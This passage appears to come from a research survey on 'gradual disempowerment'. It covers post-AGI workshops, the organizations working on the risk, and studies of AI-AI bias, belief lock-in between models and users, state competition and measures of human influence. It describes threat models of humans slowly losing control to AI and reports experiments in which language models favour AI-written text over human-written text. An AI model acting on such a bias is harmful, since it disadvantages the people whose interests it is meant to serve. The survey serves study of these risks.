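The first workshop, on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML, which had accepted the short version of the paper. The organizers wanted to know whether any equilibrium, meaning a state of society that tends to persist once reached, would be good for people. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, names the organizers in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* as Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, four of the paper's six authors. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds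 a chair, supported the event.

In their call for participants, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organizers planned to draw on political theory, economics, history, mechanism design (the design of rules under which self-interested people produce a good result) and Kulveit's own subject, hierarchical agency. They proposed five questions, which in plainer words were:

- If every AI were aligned with one person, would that be enough to solve the world's coordination problems?
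- Will the agents that matter keep getting larger, or will they exist at several scales at once?
- Could civilization settle into one of several very different states?
- If competition leaves everyone with just enough to survive, can values that bring no competitive advantage last?
- What evidence could tell us which path we are on?

The organizers called these questions empirical, but nobody can observe the answers to the first four yet. The first question resembles Davidson's objection that loyal, truthful AI would let people bargain their way out of trouble. The second comes directly from the Prague group's theory of agents made of other agents.

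Thirteen people gave talks. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the keynotes. Morgan MacInnes came from political science and Kirthana Singh Khurana from law, while most of the others worked in machine learning or for AI nonprofits. No speaker came from an economics or history department, although the call named both subjects. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a "highly curated" audience from universities, industry, government, philanthropy and research organizations, but doesn't give its size.

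Most of the talks were too short to go into much detail. The institute's recordings total just over two hours, and the two keynotes take up 52 minutes of that. The other eleven talks average less than seven minutes each.

Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He didn't think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan he could see was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

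That is the judgement of one well-informed person who helped to write the paper. It is some evidence about the state of the field, but weaker evidence that no good path exists. Duvenaud wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, so the workshop did not really test whether experts could come up with a path. He thought that experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish, and that pressing them would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the subject is.

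MacInnes argued that technology can push states to treat their own citizens worse, and concluded that this happens "under sufficiently competitive conditions". Schaeffer, who was bothered by this kind of vagueness, wrote in his notes that he couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The word "sufficiently" makes the claim hard to disprove, because if a technology arrives and citizens do well, one can always reply that the competition wasn't fierce enough. The organizers had scheduled a direct reply, in which Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI used a model of two competing states to argue that citizens' welfare can survive. Later researchers can ask how many competitors it takes before Patell's result fails.

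### San Diego, December 2025

In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a second one-day meeting, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025. It overlapped with the first day of NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences. Kulveit again helped to organize it, as did Maria Kostylew and Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had spoken in Vancouver. Attendance was free but by invitation only.

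The organizers replaced the general question about equilibria with three practical themes, which correspond to the economy, culture and state in the 2025 paper. Under economics, they asked how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way once machines can do essentially all important work. Under culture, they asked what happens when AI companions and AI art become more compelling than the human alternatives, or when AI systems develop a culture of their own. Under governance, they asked how people could stay involved when machines do the job faster and better.

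They also stated two assumptions: that AI will eventually transform society, and that advanced AI "will be controllable or alignable". The second sets aside takeover by misaligned AI so that participants can ask what would still go wrong without it. Some participants doubted that assumption. One organizer reported a productive tension between people who think alignment is easy and want to solve the remaining problems, and people who think it is hard and hope the subject will persuade others to halt AGI altogether.

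The nine speakers on the draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* filled some of the gaps left by the first meeting. They included Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, who had written the accumulative risk scenario that Jedlička criticized along with the paper. Deger Turan, one of the paper's authors, was to speak on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control. Four of the nine worked for AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Midjourney and Zyphra), while none of the thirteen speakers in Vancouver had been listed with such a company.

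The organizers' reflections were more cheerful this time. One said that nobody yet had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that people were beginning to converge on useful perspectives and ways to attack the problem. The same organizer noticed that participants mostly became less pessimistic when they saw others working hard, and more pessimistic when they thought about the problem themselves. If that is right, the improvement in mood is little evidence of progress toward a solution. Convergence is also easier in an invited group drawn to a niche subject than it would be among economists or political scientists at large.

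A participant who commented on those reflections had a different impression. The participant wrote that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics after AGI, mainly because thinking about such questions isn't anyone's job, and only secondarily because the questions are difficult. The participant wasn't sure what the organizers should have done differently.

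In the same discussion, the organizer listed among the day's lessons that a proper basic income for everyone in the world would be enormously expensive. A reader objected that after superintelligence a 1 percent share of the AI companies would be plenty, and another asked for a link to the calculation. As a rough estimate, paying eight billion people ten dollars a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, or around a quarter of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, the same payments would take less than 3 percent of it. So the organizer was right about today's economy, and the first reader was right about a much larger one. The transition between them is difficult because, as the organizer pointed out, the people who need the money may not have much leverage to demand it by the time it exists.

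The remark about jobs is a little too strong. Korinek studies the economics of advanced AI for a living, and Anna Yelizarova, who spoke at both meetings according to their programmes, leads an organization that prepares for its economic effects. But the remark fits most of the other speakers, who train models, run a forecasting platform or work on an image generator, and the organizers, who are mainly machine learning and AI safety researchers.

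### Berkeley, May 2026

Duvenaud announced the third meeting for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. It was the first to last two days and the first that the organizers didn't hold alongside a machine learning conference. Holding it separately probably made it easier to attract people who had no other reason to be at ICML or NeurIPS. The call, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was addressed to economists, political scientists and sociologists as well as machine learning researchers.

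Ten speakers had signed up by then, one of them tentatively. They included Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, whose essays on slow loss of control came out years before the 2025 paper, and David Krueger, who co-wrote that paper. Michael Muthukrishna studies how cultures evolve, and Samuel Hammond was to speak on statecraft. Krueger was to speak on how to pause the development of AGI, so the meeting was also open to people who want to avoid the future that the workshops discuss.

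The themes had changed again. Political economy and cultural change remained, but much of the programme was now about the AI systems themselves: how they will think about themselves, what it would mean for them to be independent economic actors, and where their values will come from. In the first two calls, the organizers had mostly asked what happens to people as machines take over their roles. In the third, they also treated the machines as possible members of society, with a notion of goodness that people might or might not share. The Prague group also turned towards the psychology of language models, and several of Duvenaud's other posts from around that time are about how AI systems understand their own identity.

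In Vancouver the organizers asked whether values that bring no competitive advantage could survive. They kept this question nearly unchanged for Berkeley, asking whether there are equilibria that preserve "non-competitive human values". A weekly day of rest is a simple example. A shop that closes on Sundays can survive if the law closes its rivals too, or if its staff would otherwise leave. But AI staff don't leave, and a country that enforces the law may lose business to one that doesn't. After two meetings in ten months, the organizers still considered the general problem open.

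The series' talks in July, the draft programme for December and the speakers announced for May include 31 different people, and only Yelizarova appears on more than one list. Inviting new speakers each time helps the series recruit across disciplines. But speakers who don't return have little occasion to answer criticism or report how a proposal fared, so most of the continuity has to come from the organizers and from what participants do between meetings.

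Participants' views of the Berkeley meeting are harder to establish. As of November 2026, Duvenaud had posted the call for it on LessWrong, where he had also published his reflections on the first meeting, but he had not posted an account of how it went or announced a fourth. The speakers and themes show only what the organizers intended, and he has not publicly followed up on the December claim that people were starting to converge.

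### Other meetings and the general press

Other people now hold meetings about life after AGI, but these meetings have little to do with disempowerment. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* took place in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a third large machine learning conference. None of its six organizers co-wrote the paper.

The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a satellite event of ICML 2026 in Seoul, started from the hopes of the people who run the leading AI companies, such as a century of biological progress in a decade. Its stated aim was to close the gap between what AI can do and who benefits. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, the institute's programme on positive futures, had spoken in Vancouver, so the two communities overlap, but they address different problems. A workshop could fully meet the Foresight Institute's standard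 and still leave people as powerless as they are in BlueDot's 2040.

The argument reached a general audience in October 2026, when CBS News published Shaun Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. In the article's summary, a researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Raviv is a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI, so the article is better evidence that the idea has spread within AI philanthropy than that newsrooms took it up on their own.

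### Organizations that name the risk

If the participant in San Diego was right, the way to make progress is to make these questions somebody's job. An organization has done that if its stated mission names the risk, it pays people to work on it, and those people have published something. Many organizations are interested in the subject but don't meet all three conditions.

AHA Labs, short for "AI for Human Agency", names the risk most plainly. In AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, project lead Nowe Moore argues that gradual disempowerment continues unchecked because science has no reliable way to measure it. To build one, she proposes a pilot project that would combine experiments on AI models with daily questionnaires for people who use AI, and turn the results into a risk score for different kinds of decision.

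Moore defines the risk more narrowly than Kulveit and colleagues. She looks for people who can no longer follow how decisions are made, can't decide without AI, or decide freely but without affecting the outcome. Her definition would include a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends, but not a factory owner who fully understands the plan to replace the workforce, although the owner's decision does more to weaken the state's dependence on its citizens. Her score could be useful to a bank or a hospital and still miss much of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

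For now AHA Labs consists of a website, a detailed plan and one named project lead, with informal mentors from Google, MATS and universities. Its timetable is ambitious for a project without secure funding. It plans to find funders and produce first results in the middle of 2026, and to have prototype monitoring tools by the end of the year.

Workshop Labs got much further before it stopped being independent. Luke Drago co-founded the company to combat disempowerment by building AI models aligned with their individual users. This responds directly to the paper, in which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to serve mostly institutions. An assistant that served its user would give ordinary people AI of their own to counter the institutions' AI. But each person's assistant would still have to compete with whatever a bank or government can afford.

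Drago's company appears to draw at least as much on his own writing as on the paper. He co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on how mass automation could disempower people economically, and previously led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact. According to his MATS profile, Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI company where Drago now works on the technical staff. The people and the technology may have more influence there, but the mission now depends on a company with its own investors and competitors.

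Drago also mentors researchers at MATS with Rudolf Laine, in a stream whose subjects include "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics". Trainees can learn to work on this kind of risk there, but few specialized organizations exist to hire them afterwards.

Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organize the public against the "societal-scale risks of AI" and to end the race to superintelligence. The first three jobs in its launch post, *my new nonprofit evitable is hiring*, are in operations, communications and running the chief executive's office, with movement organizers to come later. None of the three is a research job. Evitable is the clearest case of a new organization started by one of the paper's authors, but its mission covers much more than gradual disempowerment. Its strategy also assumes that the public can still stop the process, which the paper's account of lobbying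 and lost leverage puts in doubt. Campaigning early is a sensible response if the paper is right about the direction but wrong about how helpless people will be.

Telic Research was Douglas's affiliation when the paper came out, so it can't have been formed in response to the paper. People in this field know it mainly from that affiliation.

### Organizations that hold one part of it

The larger and better established organizations tend to work on one part of the problem under another name. The Windfall Trust, which Yelizarova leads, works on income. At the Vancouver workshop she said its mission was to prepare society for economic disruption from AI and ensure that the windfall benefits everyone. It was working with Turan's Metaculus to predict which of several economic scenarios will occur. The scenarios differ in whether AI assists or replaces workers and in how widely available it is.

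The Meaning Alignment Institute was working on how to describe human values to machines well before 2025. Its researcher Ryan Lowe argued in Vancouver that nobody can align AI properly without also considering the institutions that build and use it, a view close to the Prague group's founding idea.

Aviv Ovadya of the AI and Democracy Foundation also spoke in Vancouver. The foundation works on what the paper calls explicit control, and says on its *Careers* page that AI is reshaping the structures of power that underlie democracy. Few groups in this area have as much practical experience with institutions. Its members have together designed or led more than thirty intensive public deliberations for governments and public utilities, and helped write a United Nations handbook on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations.

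The Schwartz Reisman Institute is older and broader than any of these. Its work ranges from copyright to health, and gradual disempowerment is among the interests of one of its professors. The institute provided the first workshop with money, a public platform and academic standing.

| Organization | Risk named in mission? | Paid staff? | Published work? | Link to the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
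| AHA Labs | Yes | One project lead, seeking funders | A research plan | Newer, built around the same concept |
| Workshop Labs | Yes, as "disempowerment" | Yes, now part of Thinking Machines | Co-founder's essays | Developed alongside it |
| Evitable | No | Yes, hiring its first team | Campaigning, not research | Founded by a co-author |
| Telic Research | Unclear | Unclear | Byline on the paper | Already existed |
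| Windfall Trust | No, economic disruption | Yes | Economic scenarios | Separate origin |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | No, values and institutions | Yes | Yes | Already existed |
| AI and Democracy Foundation | No, democratic systems | Yes, and hiring | Yes | Already existed |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute | No, technology and society | Yes | Yes, on many subjects | Already existed |

Workshop Labs came closest to meeting all three conditions but is no longer a separate organization. The older organizations have the staff and publications, but they would be doing their work even if the paper had never appeared.

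Organizations that each work on one part of the problem could still miss how the parts interact, whether or not they use the name. Suppose the Windfall Trust designs a good scheme for paying everyone a share of AI profits, a citizens' assembly run by the AI and Democracy Foundation recommends it, and Parliament passes it over the objections of the companies that will have to pay. Twenty years later, those companies supply nearly all the state's revenue, few voters have jobs, so few can strike, and a new government wants to halve the payments. The scheme is in danger, even though each organization did its part well, because the economy has changed what politics can protect. The paper's main contribution was to study this interaction between the economy and politics, and none of these organizations has taken it as its central task.

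## From an argument to research questions

An organization that mainly studied gradual disempowerment would need questions it could answer. A *research programme* is a set of questions with methods, people and results that build on one another and could show the starting idea to be wrong. The 2025 paper offers a starting idea, but most of its premises are too broad for a test to disprove.

The claim that states will serve people less once they need people's work less is hard to disprove. If a state automates and its hospitals get worse, the claim looks right, but if they improve, a defender can reply that the state still needs some workers or that the decline will come later. A narrower claim would be that when the share of a state's revenue that comes from wages falls by ten percentage points, its health spending falls as a share of national income within ten years. A researcher could check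 this against the accounts of forty countries and find it false. Others could then use the same figures to ask about schools or police.

Even then, a negative result would settle little unless supporters of the broad argument had said beforehand that it depends on the narrow claim. When Kulveit and colleagues posted about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, citing the passages on oil states as an existing example.

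### The authors' own agendas

Kulveit and colleagues divide the work into four kinds: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems of people and AI. They also list some basic questions: how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, whether there are thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and how to tell whether a remedy works.

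"Gradual Disempowerment" gives reasons to doubt many of the obvious remedies. Mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI may own would probably be stopgaps, because firms have more to gain from evading a rule when it costs them more profit. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them, so an economic remedy would add to the political problem. Even direct democracy might backfire by exposing the state to AI's effects on culture. Researchers could turn each of these predicted side effects into a study of a tax, a subsidy or a voting reform.

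In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, the paper's other lead author, listed projects he would pursue if he had far more time. Some respond to critics. Douglas thinks that property rights will not protect people's influence by default, and objects that many existing models assume those rights will hold. He would rather study when they have broken down and why they are stable now. He also wants histories of power changing hands, including the mostly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, the East India Company's rule in India, and Norway's success in avoiding the usual politics of oil.

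The more technical projects include simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether groups can escape bad but stable situations. Another is building tests that reward AI for working well with people, since most current tests reward it for working alone. Douglas most wished he could work on indicators of disempowerment himself, but was not trying to. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. He had received seven when he last updated the post.

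Douglas also warns against treating the whole problem as competition between firms or states. People can harm themselves with a new drug even if no rival forces them to take it, and bureaucracies seek influence even without market pressure. He may be right, but this makes the argument harder to test, because a study that found competition harmless would refute only part of it. One commenter who questioned the project on human-AI teamwork admitted they couldn't form a picture of gradual disempowerment that both made sense and matched the paper. If an engaged reader can't do that, two researchers may easily test different things under the same name.

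### Whether AI buyers prefer AI sellers

If AI systems do more of the world's buying and hiring, people could lose business for reasons unrelated to the quality of what they sell. *AI-AI Bias*, published in July 2025 by the Prague group with Walter Laurito and others, tested one such reason. The experiment was based on studies in which researchers send employers identical job applications under, say, Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. In this case, the two offers differed in whether a person or a language model had written the description.

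The team collected 109 product advertisements, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. Five language models then wrote their own versions. GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote new advertisements from the list, so that both versions described the same product. The models wrote abstracts from the full text of the papers, with a length limit because their abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the originals.

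Each of the five models then acted as an assistant recommending a product to a client, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, and saw every pair of descriptions in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The percentages show how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

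| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Models might choose AI-written text simply because it is better, so the human comparison is essential. That explanation looks weak for products, since people mostly preferred the human-written advertisements. It is harder to dismiss for abstracts, because people liked GPT-4's versions too. The 2024 version of *AI-AI Bias* called its test with abstracts inconclusive for that reason. The published version counts the remaining gap between models' and people's preferences as evidence of bias, although the human results for abstracts had hardly changed. The earlier caution still seems right for abstracts, and there is no gap to explain for films described by GPT-3.5.

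Thirteen assistants is also a small sample, as the team acknowledges, and they weren't spending their own money. They could answer "no preference", and the 2024 percentages count those answers as not choosing the AI text, but leave out the models' invalid answers. Excluding both kinds of answer would raise people's preference for GPT-3.5's product advertisements in the 2024 version from 29 to 34 percent. This correction is small compared with the gap for products, but it matters more for abstracts.

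Every pair of texts appeared in both orders. In the runs that recorded the order, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that a typical selector model chose the text in the same position both times for about 40 percent of the items. This position bias pulls the results towards 50 percent, so it is more likely to have hidden a preference than to have created one.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models on résumés, where more is at stake than in shopping for films. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), their measure of models' bias towards their own résumés over human-written ones ranges from 68 to 88 percent. They also report that models favour their own résumés over those of other models. The reanalysis of the Prague data did not detect such a preference for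 products, abstracts and films. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average own-model advantage of about 3.4 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller one. The preference may also differ between advertisements and résumés.

The Prague team describes two ways the bias could hurt people. In the first, AI remains an assistant, and sellers must pay for it to write their pitches. That is an unfair cost, but people still make the sales. In the second, AI agents trade for themselves, outsiders can't use the best writing models, and the agents gradually come to deal mostly with one another. Only the second comes close to gradual disempowerment, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether such closed markets will develop.

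Competition might even protect people here. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate lose money and their bias stops affecting the market. A company whose purchasing AI picks worse goods because it favors their descriptions should then lose to a company with a better AI. The Prague team replies that in later economic models, where markets have frictions or people reason imperfectly, discrimination can last. The experiment doesn't show which view is right, because the goods in each pair were the same, so the buyer lost nothing from the bias.

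A useful next experiment would make the human seller's product cheaper or better by known amounts and measure how much value the AI gives up to get the description it prefers. If current models gave up almost nothing, this route to disempowerment would look minor. If a large sample of ordinary shoppers chose AI-written advertisements as often as the models did, that would undermine the claim of bias itself. Either result would remove one mechanism but would not affect the argument about taxes and votes. Another reason to repeat the experiment is that the published one used models from 2023 and 2024.

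### Beliefs that circulate between models and users

Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations to study whether this loop could cause lock-in, where a population's beliefs become fixed.

Suppose 100 people each measure the temperature of a lake every day with an imperfect thermometer. Each tells a chatbot their current best estimate, and the chatbot combines the estimates and reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier readings. They therefore count those readings twice, and when they give the chatbot their updated estimates, it counts the readings again.

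In the mathematical model, the outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, with 1 meaning full trust. Each round trip from users to AI and back multiplies the weight of an old reading by this quantity. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.09, the quantity is 0.81, so after ten round trips the old reading has about 12 percent of its original weight, and fresh readings can correct early mistakes. If both trust levels are 0.11, the quantity is 1.21, and after ten round trips the old reading has nearly seven times its original weight. That weight keeps growing exponentially, while fresh readings arrive at a steady rate and can never outweigh it.

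Qiu and colleagues prove that at or below a value of 1 the group is certain to reach the truth, and above 1 it is certain not to. However, a group that never reaches the truth may still get very close to it. If each thermometer is independently off by about a degree, the average of 100 first-day readings is off by only about a tenth of a degree. A group stuck near that average would be overconfident but almost correct. The error is more serious when many people start with the same mistake, or when the truth changes after the group has settled on a belief. Large numbers of users also don't guarantee lock-in, since Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

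In the simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who could see everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. After 200 rounds, the opinions on all four topics had clustered near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't test whether such evidence would break it.

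The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 chats that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed roughly 98,000 that looked mostly like automated use. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, sorted them into a tree from general to specific, and scored how varied they were, from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. Their main test used the 2.5 percent of concepts most tied to morality, politics or religion.

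The results were mixed. On that main measure, variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if models retrained on recent human data narrow what people talk about. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

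Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks, and the questions people type into a chatbot are an imperfect guide to what they believe. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension changes chatbot answers for randomly chosen volunteers. If people who used the altered chatbots kept equally varied opinions, or changed their minds readily when they saw good evidence, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

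A later experiment, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), gives firmer evidence about one half of the loop. It tested what happens when a model "improves" people's posts about contested subjects. Google's Gemma 3 shifted the expressed opinion on every topic tested, usually towards support, but it shifted posts about atheism towards opposition. Models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked, so their answers would not have predicted their edits. The experiment shows that AI can change the opinions people appear to express, but not that writers or readers change their minds, or that the next model learns from the edited posts.

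Lock-in also partly conflicts with the larger argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to drift away from what is good for people as machines produce more of it, whereas Qiu and colleagues expect it to stop changing. If models keep repeating people's existing values back to them, those values might survive longer. Lock-in would still help cause disempowerment if people became stuck in the belief that nothing is wrong, because they would then fail to respond in time. To test this, a study would have to track people's opinions about institutions and AI and check whether bad news still changes them.

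### Whether competition makes states neglect their citizens

Morgan MacInnes argued in Vancouver that rivalry can make states treat their own people worse, based on historical work with Allan Dafoe. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the claim was that this "sometimes" happens. MacInnes and others had also published an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024) on competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states, a month before the gradual disempowerment paper appeared.

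A few well-chosen episodes can prove that something happens sometimes, but not that it usually does, and competition has often worked the other way. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud argues that competition between countries helped produce democracy, because countries whose people were educated and could vote fought better and produced more. On his account, competition rewards states for cultivating whatever they need, and people benefited because states needed them.

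A good historical test would therefore separate the effects of fierce competition from those of people becoming less useful. Researchers could first list technologies that made ordinary soldiers or workers less necessary, without looking at what happened to those people, and then compare how states under strong and weak military threat treated them. If most states under strong threat kept protecting people they no longer needed, that would be strong evidence against this part of the argument.

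Liam Patell replied to MacInnes with a model of two states based on evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive when successful ones spread. The good outcome in such a model is an equilibrium in the sense that neither state gains by changing course alone.

A game with invented numbers shows how this can work. Each year, two rival governments decide whether to protect their citizens or to strip away protections and spend the money on competing. If both protect, each gains 3. If both strip, each gains 1, because they have made their citizens poorer without getting ahead of each other. If only one strips, it gains 5 and its rival gets 0. In a single year, a government gains more by stripping whatever its rival does, so both strip and each gains 1 instead of 3.

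Now suppose the rivalry lasts ten years on average, neither government knows when it will end, and one of them protects its citizens as long as the other does. A rival that does the same can expect 30 in total. A rival that strips gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each of the remaining nine, for a total of 14. Protection then survives because the retaliation lasts longer than the gain from abandoning it. But two governments that always strip are also in equilibrium, and this can last just as long, because one that tried protection first would get 9 instead of 10.

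The example also suggests two ways such an equilibrium might fail. With more rivals, someone is more likely to break the bargain. If each government has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it for a generation, two will both do so about 90 percent of the time, but twenty will all do so only about 36 percent of the time. The bargain would also fail if one year's advantage let a government dominate its rival permanently, because that government would collect 5 every year without retaliation, for a total of 50 instead of the 30 from restraint. Whether AI gives that kind of lead probably matters more than the number of states.

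A third weakness is that the reward of 3 assumes a government gains from protecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will remove much of that gain, in which case two states could keep peace with each other and still neglect their people. A two-state result addresses the claim that competition must lead to neglect, but not the claim about taxes and labour. To address both, a model would need many states, the possibility of outright victory and rulers who don't need their citizens. If citizens' welfare survived in such a model under a wide range of assumptions, the main argument would be much weaker.

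### Testing forecasts on the past

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he sees a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. Davidson thinks that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is far less likely than coups or misaligned AI. These estimates can't be scored for decades, and neither man has a record of similar forecasts about whole societies that others could use to judge how much to trust him.

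One emerging project that Duvenaud describes would get around this by training language models only on text up to a past date, such as 1950. Researchers could use such a model to forecast later decades and check the forecasts against what happened. If events given an 80 percent probability happened about 80 percent of the time, and the forecasts were better than projections of old trends, there would be some reason to trust the same method with a model trained on today's text. The eventual aim is to forecast how policies, such as a tax on AI profits, would affect the future. Duvenaud describes this area of research as at the "beta" stage, so the proposal is best judged by its design.

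The design has several difficulties. Later information can leak into the training text, for example when a novel from 1948 is taken from a 1990 edition with a modern introduction. Earlier cutoff dates leave less text to learn from, so a model trained only on text up to 1800 may forecast badly just because it is weak. Results on a hundred questions about the 1970s are also correlated, because a model that missed the oil shock would get many of them wrong. Finally, nobody can score a forecast about the effects of a policy that no government adopted.

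The hardest problem, already seen in the cases of Norway and the oil states, is that no past society could do without human work. A model that forecasts the twentieth century well may still fail on the first society that can. Good scores on the twentieth century would make the model's forecasts of gradual disempowerment more credible than a guess, but a low forecast would be weak evidence against the argument.

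Researchers could use the method to test the argument more directly by treating its central idea, that groups lose influence when others stop needing them, as a forecasting rule. Duvenaud's favourite example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Researchers could choose fifty groups in advance, from craftsmen and cavalry to clergy and landowners, and ask models with suitable cut-off dates what would become of each. If forecasts that used the rule were no better than forecasts that ignored it, the result would be evidence against gradual disempowerment. Testing many groups would also be fairer than relying on the aristocracy alone, since Duvenaud chose that example knowing how it ended.

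### How far the results connect

The four lines share a concern and several people, but so far they don't amount to a research programme. The first version of *AI-AI Bias* appeared six months before the 2025 paper, and MacInnes's article also predates it, so neither began as a test of it. Within subjects, results are building on each other as they should. Patell answered MacInnes directly, and other researchers have reanalysed the Prague group's data. This happens much less across subjects. Qiu's mathematical model doesn't use the Prague group's measurements, and Patell's result doesn't depend on the findings of either.

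The two studies of language models would be easiest to connect with the work on AI-edited posts. The Prague group measured how often models choose AI-written text over human text, and the editing experiment measures how far a model shifts an opinion each time it rewrites a post. Qiu and colleagues need numbers for how strongly people and models influence each other, which they currently assume or set by instruction. A joint study could let models choose which posts people see, edit those posts, and train on the replies, and could measure whether the range of readers' opinions narrows. A negative result would weaken the cultural part of the argument. Researchers could also use the measured strengths of influence in simulations of elections or markets.

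The work on states is harder to connect to experiments with advertisements and chatbots, which reveal little about when a government stops needing its citizens. Studying that question would require data on taxes, armies and public services, collected over decades using agreed definitions.

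## Measuring human influence

Researchers who want agreed definitions have to define influence first. People have influence over an outcome to the extent that it would change if they wanted something else. For example, a town's residents have influence over their buses if the timetable changes when they want a different one. If software plans the routes and everyone happens to like them, the buses may be cheaper and more punctual than before, and surveys will show that residents are satisfied, but they may still have no way to get a different timetable. Income, output and satisfaction can therefore all rise while people lose influence.

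Influence in this sense depends on what would have happened under other conditions, which nobody can observe. Duvenaud told Wiblin that claims about disempowerment are "very hard to operationalise" because they involve such counterfactuals and require first defining what it means for a group to want something. Members of a large group rarely all want the same thing, which makes that definition difficult.

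*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilization could fail, uses separate quantities for how much influence people have now and whether they could keep or regain it. The first, H, runs from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. The second, Q, is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence in a given scenario. A country whose ministers still overrule their AI advisers, but which no longer trains anyone to replace those ministers, might score high on H and low on Q. Under the paper's definition of meaningful influence, people needn't supervise every action, but they must be able to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works.

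Figures on how widely people use AI can't supply either number. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer who has AI write all the code may be building things they couldn't have built a year ago, or may no longer understand the product. Counting the options open to people doesn't solve the problem either. In the post's example, someone given a remote control for the whole universe, with unlabeled buttons, gains many options but very little power.

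### Counting who can settle a decision

A more exact approach is to ask which groups of participants can get their way. Moon and Boudreaux take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report that RAND, an American policy research organization, published in April 2026. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to study groups that contain both people and AI systems.

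The model's basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of participants who can settle a collective decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it loses that power when any member leaves. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members are decisive, but they aren't minimal, because three would be enough. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which sets of participants have the power to decide;
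- the size of minimal coalitions, meaning how few participants it takes;
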